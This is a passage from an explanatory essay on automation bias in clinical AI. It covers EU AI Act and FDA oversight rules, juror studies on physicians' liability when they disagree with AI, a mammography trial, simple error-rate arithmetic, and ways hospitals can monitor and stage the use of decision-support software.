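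Awareness is a modest requirement, and it would do little to expose an error like the one in the July 2026 study, which can't be detected from any single patient's case.

The requirement to watch for malfunctions and "unexpected performance" comes closer to what the physicians needed. To detect the error in their label, they would have needed a record of recoveries by label and by treatment. Article 14 leaves open who should keep that record, because the software provider can either build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. The article also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, is the only use for which the Act requires two qualified people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and even that requirement has exceptions.

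Hospitals have duties of their own under Article 26. *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, lists assigning oversight to competent people, monitoring the system, and suspending its use if it poses a risk. These duties probably matter more than Article 14 for an error like the one in the study, because a hospital has enough patients to detect the error.

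None of this applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Medical devices are in the later group. Companies had long asked whether AI devices already covered by the EU's medical device rules must also meet the AI Act's high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that a political agreement in May 2026 settled that they must. So the AI Act's rules on automation bias would not apply to a European hospital's use of a patient classification system of this kind until August 2028.

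### What the FDA expects doctors to check

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check software's advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates that software. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that on January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on this exemption. The FDA replaced the new version on January 29.

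According to the latest version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which isn't legally binding, software has to meet four conditions to be exempt:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional without replacing or directing their judgment.
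- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

If software meets all four criteria, the FDA does not regulate it as a device, and the doctor takes on some of the review that the agency would otherwise do. To make that possible, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, how it performed in clinical studies, and which patients their data came from. It also recommends that the software tell the doctor if information about the patient is missing.

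The label in the July 2026 study came with no such explanation, so it would almost certainly have failed the last condition. ArteraAI, the prostate cancer test, fails the first because it analyses scanned biopsy slides, which the FDA counts as medical images. But the FDA gives an example quite similar to the study's label. The software in that example uses medical history and symptoms to sort patients with chronic low back pain into a single recommended course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. If it meets the other conditions and a professional reviews the result, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

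Suppose the developers of such a program tested it properly and explain it well, but at one hospital the patients it refers to surgeons benefit no more from surgery than the patients it doesn't refer would. A doctor there could read the whole explanation, find it convincing, and not discover the problem. Reviewing the basis for a recommendation can show whether it was reasonable to make, but somebody has to look at what happens to the hospital's patients to find out whether it is right for them.

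The FDA discusses automation bias mainly as a problem of time. It says the bias increases when doctors must act urgently, and that software for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. More time would help a doctor check a scan or read a guideline, but it would not have exposed the error in the study's label.

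### What happens to a doctor who disagrees

Even a physician who notices an error may hesitate to act on it. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes an April 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors. Under the policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Physicians must justify their decisions even when they cannot explain how a complex AI reached its recommendation.

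That should encourage doctors to check an AI's advice, but research with mock jurors suggests that agreeing with it may be legally safer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November on a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that the journal *NEJM AI* had published in mid-2025.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One did not mention AI, and in the others an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too. Some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. For the brain bleed, the results included these:

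| What participants read | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but looked considerably more culpable when an AI had been right. In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer. The radiologist may have been slightly better protected when the AI made the same mistake, but with about 260 people per version, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance.

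These radiologists had disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right, so the study can't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm. A doctor who correctly ignores a false alarm is unlikely to be sued, because there is usually no injured patient. But nobody knows in advance whether an alarm is false, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to go along with it or order another scan. Bernstein worries that this will lead to more "defensive medicine". In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey from June 2026, 21 of 65 radiologists said they were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

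A second study is closer to the drug label because it concerns treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a case in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* in which a woman with ovarian cancer was harmed after her doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either followed or rejected its advice. The participants were 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults, who imagined being jurors, and 248 German physicians, who imagined being medical experts. Such experts' opinions often decide malpractice cases in Germany. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

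| Dose the patient received | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale.)

For the same dose and the same harm, all three groups rated the doctor's decision as more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, although two of the six differences were not statistically significant. Doctors who rejected AI advice to give the standard dose got clearly lower ratings than those who followed it, but when the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, doctors got similar ratings whether they followed or rejected its advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude from this second comparison that the law leaves doctors more discretion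 when an AI recommends something unusual.

Even the lowest ratings were above the middle of the scale, so it's hard to say how many verdicts these differences would change. It's also unclear how the differences would apply to the drug in the July 2026 study, which is too new to have a standard use. But the physicians in that study had no reason to fear a lawsuit, because the patient was fictional. If doctors feel safer agreeing with an AI, a wrong label could influence them more in a real hospital than it did in the experiment.

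Telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes led them to blame the radiologist less, including when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. Publishing error rates could therefore make doctors more alert to mistakes and make it safer for them to disagree with the AI. The American Medical Association wants to require AI companies to disclose performance data and carry liability insurance. In November 2026 it also called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would give companies more reason to look for errors, but might give doctors less reason to do so.

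Bettelheim also cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that physicians were consistently seen as more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. When an error shows only across many patients, physicians therefore get most of the blame even though they have the least data.

### When following the AI helps

A doctor who ignores a good AI also harms patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and there were no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. In the interim results, the radiologists'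 reading workload had fallen by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the news site ecancer.

The trial compared two ways of working, so its result already includes whatever automation bias the radiologists had. They did not need to catch every AI mistake for the software to be worth using. How many mistakes doctors need to catch depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well they do without it.

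Suppose doctors working alone make the wrong decision for 200 of every 1,000 patients. With an AI, they follow its advice unless they notice a mistake, and they correct every mistake they notice. If the AI is wrong for a share e of patients and the doctors catch a share c of its mistakes, the number of wrong decisions is

1,000 × e × (1 − c)

Ashoo cites a September 2026 study that gives one possible value for c. Junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and they did no better when the stakes were higher. The figure is only an illustration, because experienced doctors might catch more and GPT-4o is an old model whose mistakes may differ from those of current ones.

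| The AI is wrong for | Doctors catch nothing | Doctors catch 15.8% | Doctors catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of patients | 50 wrong decisions | 42 | 25 |
| 10% of patients | 100 | 84 | 50 |
| 30% of patients | 300 | 253 | 150 |

The AI helps wherever the number is below 200. If doctors catch 15.8% of its mistakes, it helps as long as it is wrong for fewer than about 24% of patients. So an accurate AI can do a lot of good with hardly any effective oversight, but one that is wrong for 30% of patients does harm unless doctors catch at least a third of the mistakes.

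Doctors who are more suspicious of AI advice can make more wrong decisions overall, because they also reject some good advice. Suppose the AI is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients, and a more suspicious group of doctors catches half of its mistakes but wrongly rejects 5% of its good advice. They miss 50 mistakes and add 45 of their own, for a total of 95 wrong decisions. Doctors who caught far fewer mistakes but never rejected good advice would make 84. If the AI were more accurate, the same 5% rate would mean more good advice rejected.

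The table counts all mistakes equally. If each mistake the AI causes does three times as much harm as one a doctor would have made alone, those 84 mistakes do as much harm as 252 of the doctors' own, and the patients would be better off without the AI.

The example also assumes that the AI is wrong about some patients and right about others. The label in the July 2026 study was wrong about how the two groups differed, and it would have stayed wrong for every new patient until somebody noticed. The harm from such a mistake depends on how quickly someone finds it. The monitoring program described earlier would need about 36 treated low-label patients to raise an alarm. If doctors treated patients at the average rate in Experiment 1, they would have seen about 65 low-label patients by then. If they had instead treated those patients as often as the high-label patients, about 11 more of them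 would have recovered.

### What a hospital can do

A hospital can start checking the labels before any doctor sees them, by running the software on the records of past patients. Those patients' doctors chose treatments without knowing the labels, so the records should contain treated and untreated patients with each label. The labels also can't have made their own predictions come true by changing who got treated. This evidence is weaker than the randomized trial behind the prostate cancer label, because doctors may have given the drug mainly to healthier patients. The check also isn't possible for a new drug, which has no past patients.

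A developer's test can't replace a hospital's own, because a model can fail on new patients, as the schizophrenia models did. If developers describe their data, as the FDA recommends, that can help a hospital see whether the patients in the data resemble its own, but only the hospital's own results can show whether the label works there.

Once the software is in use, the hospital can keep the running totals suggested earlier across all its doctors' patients. But if the doctors follow the label closely, the hospital will have hardly any untreated patients with a high label or treated patients with a low one to compare.

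To prevent that, the hospital could hide the label for some patients, chosen at random, and let their doctors decide as they did before. By the earlier calculation, checking for a 20-point difference in the drug's effect takes about 600 patients, divided equally among the four combinations of label and treatment. If the hospital hid the label for one patient in five, it would need at least 3,000 patients in all. Doctors would still choose which of the 600 to treat, so the comparison could be unfair if they favoured healthier patients. Randomly assigning the drug would remove this problem, but that would be a clinical trial, which requires patients' consent and is acceptable only if doctors don't know which option is better.

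Hospitals can also introduce software in stages. In a Utah pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. This goes further than decision support because the AI issues the prescription itself, but it can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

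Close review at the start is sensible, but 100 patients are too few to prove much. If the physicians find no bad prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since an AI with that rate would make no mistakes in 100 patients about one time in 20. If the physicians notice only half of the bad prescriptions, the rate could be as high as 6%. Reviewing prescriptions one at a time also reveals only mistakes that are visible in a single case. If one of the treatments worked badly for a certain group of patients, every prescription for it could look reasonable. Before loosening the review, a hospital that copied this arrangement would also have to follow up the patients and compare their outcomes.

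The hospital should decide in advance what would make it stop using the software. If it waits for the results, people who like the software can find a reason to give it more time. The rule should cover missing evidence as well as bad results. For example, the hospital could suspend the label if, after a year, there are still too few untreated patients to judge it. The hospital should also restart the count of these patients after a major update, because data from the old version may be of little use in judging the new one.

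How strict the rule should be depends on how much patients would lose if the hospital withdrew a correct label. They would lose little if it withdrew a label like the one in Experiment 1, because the drug was worth giving to everyone in the task. They would lose much more if it switched off software like the Swedish screening system, so a hospital should want stronger evidence before doing that.
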